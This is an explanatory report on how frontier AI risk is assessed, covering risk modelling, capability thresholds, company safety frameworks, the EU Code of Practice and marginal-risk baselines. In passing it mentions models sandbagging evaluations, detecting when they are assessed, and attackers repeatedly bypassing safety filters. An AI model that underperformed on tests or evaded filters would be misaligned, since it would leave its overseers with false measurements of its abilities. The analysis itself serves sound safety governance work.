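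When members of a team disagree strongly, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates, and keep the highest remaining estimate. The summary for each part of the system also gives only its highest risk level. Using the highest value makes it hard to hide a serious risk in an average, but a system with forty scenarios at level 7 gets the same summary level as a system with one. Readers therefore also need the separate table, which shows how many scenarios fall in each combination of likelihood and severity.

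The method deliberately favours breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems reasonable for finding neglected dangers, but it is riskier if a regulator uses the result as a limit. When the paper came out, the tool was an early version in its first user tests, and expert reviewers asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. Nobody will know how much a result depends on who did the scoring until separate teams assess the same model and compare the levels they get.

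### What still blocks risk modelling

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what those methods are. They held a workshop with 22 experts on catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. Several of the experts had developed the methods under discussion, which makes their frankness about the problems somewhat more credible.

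One of these methods, which Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025, starts with the damage that attackers do without AI and estimates how a model would change it. A companion study of cyberattacks uses four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their success rate and the damage per success. With invented figures, 100 attackers who each make two attacks a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause £1 million of damage per success would do £10 million of damage a year. If a model raises the number of attackers to 120, the attacks to three each and the success rate to 7%, the damage rises to £25.2 million, about two and a half times as much, even though no factor has risen by more than half.

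The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Companies publish many scores on standard tests, but Jackson and colleagues regard these mainly as evidence that a capability exists, and much less as evidence of how often criminals would use it or with what results. Incident records seldom show whether attackers used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, it will also get harder to find out what attackers could do without it, so researchers may have to run controlled experiments with recruited participants.

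Modellers fill the gaps with expert judgement, but few people know both the relevant field and how AI systems work in practice. Some researchers have used language models as simulated experts, and the models' estimates sometimes closely match human ones. This is cheap, but it is circular to use AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are, particularly if a model can detect that it is being used in an assessment.

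Most current risk models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent, which can cause very large errors. Suppose an attack has three steps and an AI system has a 10% chance of being able to do each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do all three is 0.1%. But if all three depend on the same skill, a system that can do one can do the others, and the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher. The number of possible dependencies grows quickly, though, from 10 pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Estimating them all may add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good argument for simple models.

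Attackers and defenders also adapt, sometimes within hours, but most risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. Modellers could include both sides' reactions, which would require many more uncertain inputs, or they could replace their models often. Most participants thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule alone would not be enough.

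Risk models also leave out attacks that nobody has thought of. A model that covers ten scenarios omits the risk from all the others, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can't show that a system is safe, but it can justify action, because if the risk from ten scenarios already exceeds a regulator's limit, the total risk does too.

The hardest problem is checking the estimates. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but the AI catastrophes being modeled haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by comparing its assumptions with the results of an experiment in which novice hackers use AI. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the result, but a model can pass such tests and still misestimate the risk.

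Risk modellers have not agreed on a structure either. One group may use event trees and another a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one's probability depends on the ones that lead to it. Their results for the same danger may be hard to compare. The workshop leaned towards keeping several models and looking at where their results agree, as climate scientists do. Two models might give estimates of annual damage from cyberattacks that differ tenfold, but both show that better patching would prevent more of it than tighter controls on access. That would be enough for a government deciding what to fund first, but a regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable damage would still not know whether the AI system exceeded it.

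## Capability thresholds and model tests as substitutes for a risk estimate

Most developers of frontier AI test what their models can do instead of estimating how likely the models are to cause a catastrophe. They act when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might require extra security once a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The company then doesn't have to guess how many criminals would use the model or how much damage each would do, the inputs that risk modellers find hardest to estimate. But it still needs a reason beyond the test result to think that a model below the threshold is safe enough.

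### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published a few days before the Bletchley summit, called this approach "responsible capability scaling". It lists nine processes that companies were using or considering, and does not set government policy. It suggests that a company assess a model before training as well as before release, since someone could steal a dangerous model that the company never meant to release. The company would set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and check the residual risk once those safeguards were in place. It would also prepare to pause if they weren't ready in time.

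The British paper still treated a threshold as a limit on risk. A company would start from an outcome it wanted to avoid, such as a large increase in cyberattacks, and work out which abilities could lead to it. It would then describe "specific, testable observations", so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached the threshold. According to the paper, no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, so it recommended also using expert forecasts and unexpected findings, and setting lower "buffer" thresholds so that a fast-improving model would trigger safeguards early.

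Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately mitigated them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by other factors such as safeguards.

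Each signatory also had to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had done so and six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not signatories and had not published a framework.

Most of the twelve companies based their thresholds on capabilities. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each danger, with stricter safeguards at the higher one. One of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is unusually precise. A model crosses it if OpenAI can make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. More often, the companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount.

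The meaning of "threshold" has shifted since 2023. In the British paper, an ability was evidence that a model might have exceeded a limit on risk, whereas in many company frameworks the ability itself is the limit, and the company never states how much risk goes with it.

This matters more now that the frameworks have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. For example, a company that promised only to avoid "meaningful uplift" would be hard to prosecute.

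### Two meanings of "evaluation"

"We evaluated the model's cyber risk" can mean that engineers ran hacking tests or that managers compared an estimated risk with a limit. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2025 comparison of company frameworks with standards that only the second is a risk evaluation in ISO's sense.

Some documents mix capability tests with risk estimates. The British paper recommends refining "risk evaluation frameworks", which may use both estimates of probability and assessments of current capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice mostly avoids the problem by using clumsy but clear terms. It calls the tests "model evaluations" and the decision on whether the risk is acceptable "systemic risk acceptance determination".

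ISO/IEC Guide 51 requires two decisions about whether a risk is tolerable, one before safeguards are applied and one after. Ziosi and colleagues found that few companies separate these decisions, though Microsoft compares the risk before and after mitigation.

### The procedure in the EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the most detailed official procedure for using capability thresholds. Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing to release a model that is good at hacking. The figures in this example are invented.

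The company first identifies systemic risks. It must consider the four that the Code specifies, including cyberattacks, and look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to lock town councils' computers and demand a ransom.

To analyse each risk, the company then collects information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, and runs model evaluations. In this case the model attempts 100 professional-level hacking exercises and solves 30. The Code also requires the company to model the risk and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be.

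To judge the result, the company uses tiers that it has already written into its framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The company in this example has three:

- Tier 1: the model can solve exercises for beginners
- Tier 2: it can solve at least 50 of the 100 professional exercises
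- Tier 3: it can break into a well-defended practice network without human help

The model is in tier 1. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, its safeguards work less well than it thinks, or the model improves later. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. If they are, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then reassess the risks.

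Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model. It must also review its framework at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code and includes a heading for when the company expects to reach its higher tiers.

The Code lets each company choose how much risk is acceptable. If two companies had identical models, one could therefore set its limit at tier 2 and the other at tier 3, and both would be following the procedure. CSET defends this arrangement on the grounds that a company has to choose in advance, so it can't raise its limit when a promising model turns out to exceed it.

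xAI's experience suggests that this is a real danger. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of the company's framework had specific capability thresholds, and that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded them on hacking tests. The final framework, published a month later, left those thresholds out. It isn't known whether the model's results were the reason.

The risk estimate also can't be compared directly with the tiers, because it gives the probability and severity of harm, while the tiers describe abilities. It is as if the school on its trip to the lake had estimated the chance of a drowning and then compared it with a limit on the depth of the water. The Code partly deals with this by requiring the company to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and by allowing tiers to include risk estimates. A good justification would include a way to convert abilities into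 risk, but the Code doesn't prescribe one.

### Red and yellow lines in the Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework in July 2025. It has six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. It draws on ISO 31000 and uses "evaluation" in the ISO sense of judging a risk.

A red line in this framework marks an intolerable level of danger, and a yellow line is an early warning. The two lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it. For a red-zone model, developers should suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow line works much like the buffer thresholds in the British paper.

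Assessors using the framework analyse a danger by considering where the model will operate, who or what poses the threat, and which capabilities would make the harm possible. This is broader than a capability test, since the same model could fall in different colour zones in a sealed laboratory and on the public internet. But the colours don't correspond to particular probabilities, so an assessor can't convert "yellow" into a likelihood score.

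The laboratory tried the method on the leading models of mid-2025 and found none past a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical dangers. Current models are much more capable, so these results are mainly useful as an example of the method. If a European company put the same models in "tier 1", we could not tell whether it agreed with the laboratory, because nobody has matched the tiers to the zones.

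### From a test score to an acceptable risk

Suppose the company in the European example decides to release its model, which solved 30 of the 100 hacking exercises. Its reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

- The test measures how good the model is at hacking.
- A lack of hacking skill is what holds criminals back.
- Safeguards will stop criminals from using the skill that the model does have.
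- The risk is therefore acceptable.

For a weak model, the company can rely mostly on the first two. A model that can't hack can't help a gang that lacks only hackers, even if the safeguards fail. For a strong model, the company has to rely almost entirely on the safeguards.

A low score on the test shows only that the testers did not get the model to succeed. Criminals may be better at getting it to succeed, or may have more time. If someone writes a better scaffold for long tasks, the same model might solve 55 exercises and pass the limit of 50 with no further training. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, for example if the model saw the answers during training.

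Companies reply that they test models with scaffolds and other aids, repeat the tests, and leave a margin below the threshold. Google says it gives models these aids so that the tests reflect what users will build. Anthropic's May 2025 framework required new tests after a fixed time or a given increase in compute, and Naver's requires them every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. If the company in the example thinks better scaffolds could add 25 exercises to the score, it should act at a score of 25 instead of 50, and its model has already reached 25.

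This is a good reply from a company that does the work, but most frameworks do not commit companies to doing it. Stelling and colleagues scored five of the twelve companies at zero on showing that their testers try as hard as real attackers would, and seven at 10% or less on how often they test. The margin is also a guess about future scaffolds, so it brings back some of the uncertainty that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

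The second premise, that criminals lack hacking skill, may also be false. If a gang has plenty of hackers but no safe way to collect ransoms, even a model that is excellent at hacking would add little to the danger. Another gang might lack someone who can write convincing emails in Dutch to trick council staff into revealing passwords, and a model with a low hacking score could help that gang a great deal.

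Threat modelling is the usual way to justify a threshold. A company breaks an attack into steps, identifies the steps that are hardest for attackers, and designs tests for those. Meta publishes a scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent, with the abilities that would make it possible. xAI lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Such details justify a threshold much better than a general impression that hacking is dangerous, but Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal chains.

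Even when the threat model is right, a test is more informative about the risk from weak models than from strong ones. In the example of the poisoned water supply, the risk of 1 in 10,000 assumed a 20% chance that the model can help. If a reliable test shows that it can't, that chance and the risk from this route both fall to zero. If the test shows that it can, the chance rises to 100% and the risk to 1 in 2,000. But that number still depends entirely on guesses about how likely someone is to try and how likely the attempt is to succeed, and the test doesn't improve either guess.

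The difficulties attackers face also change as tools get cheaper and criminals learn. A threshold that was right in 2025 could be too high in 2027, even for an identical model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring such changes. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it also considers information from outside the model's own tests.

Safeguards are the hardest part to establish for a strong model. Suppose that a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get help with an attack, and that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

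1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

so a filter that sounds excellent fails 87% of the time against a patient attacker. Someone could also steal the model and remove its safeguards, or simply download it if the developer has released it openly.

Developers answer that they don't rely on any single safeguard. If the company also closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance that any attempt on that account succeeds falls to about 18%. One useful answer is rarely enough for a whole attack, and the company may catch the attacker while he is collecting the rest. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards should include resistance to such attempts, monitoring of use, and limits on who gets access to the most dangerous abilities. These layers help, but an attacker with ten accounts can still make 200 attempts.

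The companies have published little evidence on how well the layers work together. None of the twelve frameworks sets a measurable requirement for safeguards against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of bypass attempts below 1%. None scored above 25% for proof that such safeguards meet their stated aims. Amazon scored 50% on the corresponding question about security against theft, because it uses formal methods to verify some of its measures.

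Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires a limit on risk, because "acceptable" means below some limit. A company that has never stated a limit can't show that its risk is below one. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm by numbers of casualties and amounts of damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. Both OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 framework also let each company consider its competitors' practices, so the safeguards it requires could depend on what another laboratory has done.

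Capability thresholds still have advantages. Risk estimates for AI catastrophes can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and experts can argue about them for months. With a threshold, a company knows what to do on the day the test results arrive, and outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check an expert's guess. These are good reasons to use a threshold as a trigger for safeguards and further analysis, but much weaker reasons to treat the risk from a model that stays below the threshold as acceptable.

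### Company frameworks and ISO standards

In the Oxford comparison, Ziosi and colleagues looked at how well five companies' frameworks fit the steps in risk management standards, including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the standard for medical devices. They chose these companies because their frameworks were among the longest established. The comparison was qualitative and gave no scores.

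| Step | What the standards ask for | What the company frameworks tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Limits that consider consequences and likelihood | Set capability thresholds, mostly in words and with few reasons |
| Identification | A broad search for risks, including gaps in knowledge | Start from a fixed list of risks |
| Analysis | Several techniques, ending in an estimated level of risk | Rely mainly on model evaluations |
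| Risk evaluation | A documented comparison of the risk with the criteria | Name who reviews the result, but rarely explain how they compare it with the threshold |
| Treatment | A justified plan, with a check on residual risk | List possible safeguards, with little on how to carry them out |

The main gap is between risk analysis and risk evaluation, because the frameworks rarely explain how test results are supposed to become estimates of likelihood and severity. They also don't specify whether thresholds for different dangers represent the same level of risk. Anthropic, for example, had thresholds called "CBRN-4" for weapons and "AI R&D-4" for automated research, and a reader might assume that the shared number means equal danger. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on US laboratory biosafety levels, which was more explanation than most companies gave.

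The companies' frameworks go further than the standards in some respects. Some have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. Some also use tests that need few resources to decide when to run more intensive ones. Microsoft, for example, looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and carries out a deeper assessment if it finds them. Meta ties its thresholds directly to a decision to stop development, withhold the model or release it.

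Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the two approaches and link every threshold to severity and likelihood. That seems right, but it would require companies to make the estimates they adopted capability thresholds to avoid. A company could start with a rough estimate, for example that it expects a model at its threshold to raise the yearly chance of a major attack by 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Outsiders would then at least have a specific estimate to dispute.

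### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of all twelve companies on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from a proposal by Siméon Campos and others, which combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Scores range from 0%, for a topic the framework never mentions, to 100%. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

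One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups, another did it for governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
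| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
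| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do. The same company would score 75% on governance, because companies can borrow committees and audits from other industries. It would score only 39% on analysis and evaluation, which suggests that no company in the industry has a good method yet.

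No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. Cohere and NVIDIA came closer to traditional risk assessment than most. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability". But they have two of the lower overall scores, partly because neither connects its ratings to detailed scenarios of how harm would happen.

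The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with careful engineers but a vague document would score badly, and one that set its thresholds far too high could score well. The ranking also depends on which practices are counted. AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped G42 write the framework that came third.

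The Oxford comparison reached similar conclusions about thresholds, but the two studies are not independent. Three of the Oxford authors worked at SaferAI, and one of them, Campos, co-wrote both studies and the proposal behind the criteria. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code. The studies' agreement is still informative because anyone can check the quotations, but it is weaker evidence than if two separate teams had found the same gap.

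Some of the study's scores are already out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% for their promises to halt development if safeguards fall short, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that the study had scored and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

### The unpublished American framework

The American government now has its own capability threshold, but it isn't public. The White House order of June 2026 told officials to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

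Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

White House officials finished the voluntary AI testing framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing hacking capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government did not disclose the text, the testing metrics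 or the date when companies would start using the framework.

The White House deliberately kept its AI framework from the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) quoted no official by name, but three people familiar with the discussions said that only participating companies would get the details. It was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework.

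By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order does not give the executive branch that power, but nobody outside the process can tell how voluntary it is in practice without seeing the text.

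The government refused on 30 October to release documents on its AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which covers the government's letter, describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, and the text was still secret when Bot Mutiny's report came out on 6 November.

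The list of withheld records includes messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials seem to have been treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its hacking exercises, developers could train models on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry American officials most. But the document is only seven pages long, so it probably doesn't contain many exercises. The government could describe the threshold in general terms and keep the tests classified.

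The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine whether a model is covered, or how much of this the public will learn. The process focuses on cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still have dangerous biological capabilities.

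## Baselines and acceptable risk

Two assessors can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree on whether its risk is acceptable. They may measure the risk against different baselines, such as a world without AI or the models already on sale, or one may tolerate more risk than the other. Most frameworks leave the developer to choose the baseline, the level of acceptable risk, or both.

### Absolute, marginal, inherent and residual risk

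Suppose hackers have a 2.3% chance of shutting down a region's hospitals this year with the help of AI models already on the market. A company wants to release a better model, which would raise the chance to 3% without safeguards or 2.5% with them. These figures are invented.

The 3% is the inherent risk, the level before safeguards, and the 2.5% is the residual risk, the level after them. Both are absolute figures because they give the total chance of a shutdown. Marginal risk is the difference between an absolute risk and a chosen baseline. With the current market as the baseline, the model adds 0.7 percentage points without its safeguards and 0.2 with them. A company that reports only "the marginal risk" should therefore say whether that figure accounts for its safeguards.

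Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that most mature safety-critical industries compare inherent and residual risk with limits they set in advance, whereas AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk.

### The baselines in use

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines. A company can compare the risk after a release with the risk in a world without AI, the risk at an earlier date, or the risk from its own previous model or its competitors' models. The table applies these baselines to the hospital example, for a company that accepts an increase in risk of up to 0.5 percentage points.

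| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.5 points | No |
| Models available in 2023 | 1.2% | 1.3 points | No |
| The company's previous model | 2.1% | 0.4 points | Yes |
| Competitors' current models | 2.3% | 0.2 points | Yes |

The British and American institutes used the third baseline in 2024, when they compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its earlier version. Some evaluators also compare a model's performance on a task with a human's. This helps measure the model's ability but doesn't show how much danger it adds.

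Numerical risk models often use a world without AI as their baseline, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers crimes such as ransomware attacks on small firms, and defines marginal risk as the risk that AI adds when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. This is the combined effect of all AI models, so a regulator deciding on one model's release would still have to work out that model's share.

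*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) divides baselines into two groups. A "pre-AI" baseline assumes no modern AI, for example only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which kind they used. If a policy doesn't specify its baseline, a reader can't tell whether "no significant increase in risk" means 0.2 points or 1.5.

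Marginal risk works less well for loss of control. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) usually prefer it for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. Nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without AI, so the marginal risk against that baseline is the total risk. A company that used its competitors' models as the baseline could still report a small marginal risk.

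### How small increases add up

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident is 1%, and a regulator accepts any release that adds no more than a tenth to the risk left by the previous one. If every release uses its full allowance, the chance after n releases is

1% × 1.1^n

which comes to about 2.6% after ten releases.

| Release | Yearly chance | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
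|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 2 | 1.21% | 0.11 points | 0.21 points |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |

Each release added less than a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, but together the releases more than doubled it. This would take one year if five companies each released two models a year and always used the newest model as the baseline. Researchers call this cumulative increase the "boiling frog" problem. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has also warned of "risk creep".

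A fixed baseline would prevent this drift. If the regulator always compared the risk with the original 1%, the second release would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 21%. Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. An allowance of 0.1 percentage points per release would slow the drift, but ten releases would still double the risk to 2%.

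European transport regulators have a stricter version of marginal risk. Their principle, GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. It allows no added risk, so the limit can't drift upwards. However, new trains usually replace old ones, whereas people can keep using an old AI model alongside the new one, particularly if they have downloaded it.

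Marginal risks also don't add up to the total. To adapt an example from *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and if one developer stopped, it would fall only to 96%. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of about 3 percentage points, even though a catastrophe is almost certain.

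Better defences can prevent the drift. If improved patching cut the risk by a tenth between releases, the reductions would slightly outweigh the increases and the chance would stay near 1%. But a regulator who looked only at the effect of each release wouldn't know whether this was happening.

### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk measures only the risk that a decision can change. In the hospital example, withholding the new model can't remove the 2.3% chance that already exists. A company that refused to release anything while the total risk was above 2% would give up the model's benefits, including any help for defenders, and the hospitals would still face that 2.3% chance.

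Marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a baseline, is easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for an absolute probability, but researchers can run an experiment in which some people have the model and others don't. In a hypothetical study, 10 of 100 novices complete a hacking exercise with internet search, 16 of another 100 with an older chatbot, and 18 of a third 100 with the new model. The new model's uplift is 8 percentage points over search and 2 over the chatbot.

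Both comparisons can be useful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such studies usually compare a model with internet search, and suggests that other language models could be a better comparison for deciding on a particular release. But it warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk grow exponentially, as in the drift example.

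The argument for assessing marginal risk is perhaps most popular in debates about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere. That is a good reason not to treat every small open model as a serious threat. The framework reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

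Relying on this argument has three problems. Most evaluations of open models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools, so developers often lack the evidence to support it. A comparison at release also misses what people do later, such as fine-tuning the model to weaken its safeguards. And a developer can't recall an open model, so each one becomes a permanent part of the baseline for the next. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls judging open releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope".

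American guidance also uses marginal risk. NIST's voluntary guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers only deliberate misuse, and only the "additional or novel" risk that a model introduces. It asks developers to identify who might misuse the model and how, estimate the likelihood and impact, and compare the result with what those people could do with existing tools. Those tools include existing AI models, so the baseline can shift as new models are released. NIST also asks developers to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and to consider a margin of safety, which should be larger for severe or uncertain risks.

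AI 800-1 is still a draft, so people who cite it as settled American policy are overstating its status. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gave the public until 15 March 2025 to comment on the second version. In December 2025 the tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed it as "processing consultation", and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. The draft also relies partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked the same month NIST released the draft.

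### Competitors' models as the baseline

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework set the most detailed conditions. If another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that this had happened and judging that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

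The test in Meta's framework was whether a catastrophe would be impossible without "this particular model". Read literally, this test is very weak. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet the condition, because attackers could always use the other one.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that expensive safeguards achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another model. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse, but only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The argument doesn't work for accidents, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people when more people use it. It is also weak for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

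A company also needs to know what its competitor's model can do and how well that model's safeguards work, but competitors often keep this information confidential. The company is likely to err in its own favour, because it saves money if it decides that its competitor is reckless. Several companies could reason this way at once, each citing the others.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when the dust from any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own dust made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

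The EU's Code of Practice seems to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to secure it. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether a company may use competitors as the baseline for other safeguards.

### Who sets the limit

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation or authority is prepared to bear. NIST lets each organisation set its own. Under NIST's draft AI 800-1, a developer documents that a release was within "the organization's risk tolerances", which may reflect its legal obligations. The draft also allows for tolerance to change as expected benefits increase, so a company could release a model this year that it would have rejected last year at the same level of risk.

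The UK government's toolkit for public bodies mostly uses the term "risk appetite". It says each department should set its own, ideally with approval from the departmental board, on a scale from "averse" to "eager". The toolkit describes setting risk appetite as the most challenging part of risk management, and warns that unclear limits will eventually stifle innovation because staff won't know what they are allowed to do. Under the EU's Code, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them.

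These arrangements suit a department buying a chatbot better than a company releasing a frontier model. The department is responsible for the public service that would suffer if the chatbot failed, whereas most victims of a cyberattack on hospitals would have no connection with the model's developer. Risk-bearing capacity, an established method for setting limits, makes this mismatch worse. It measures how much an organisation can lose without endangering its own stability, and a company can't lose more than everything it owns, however many people are harmed.

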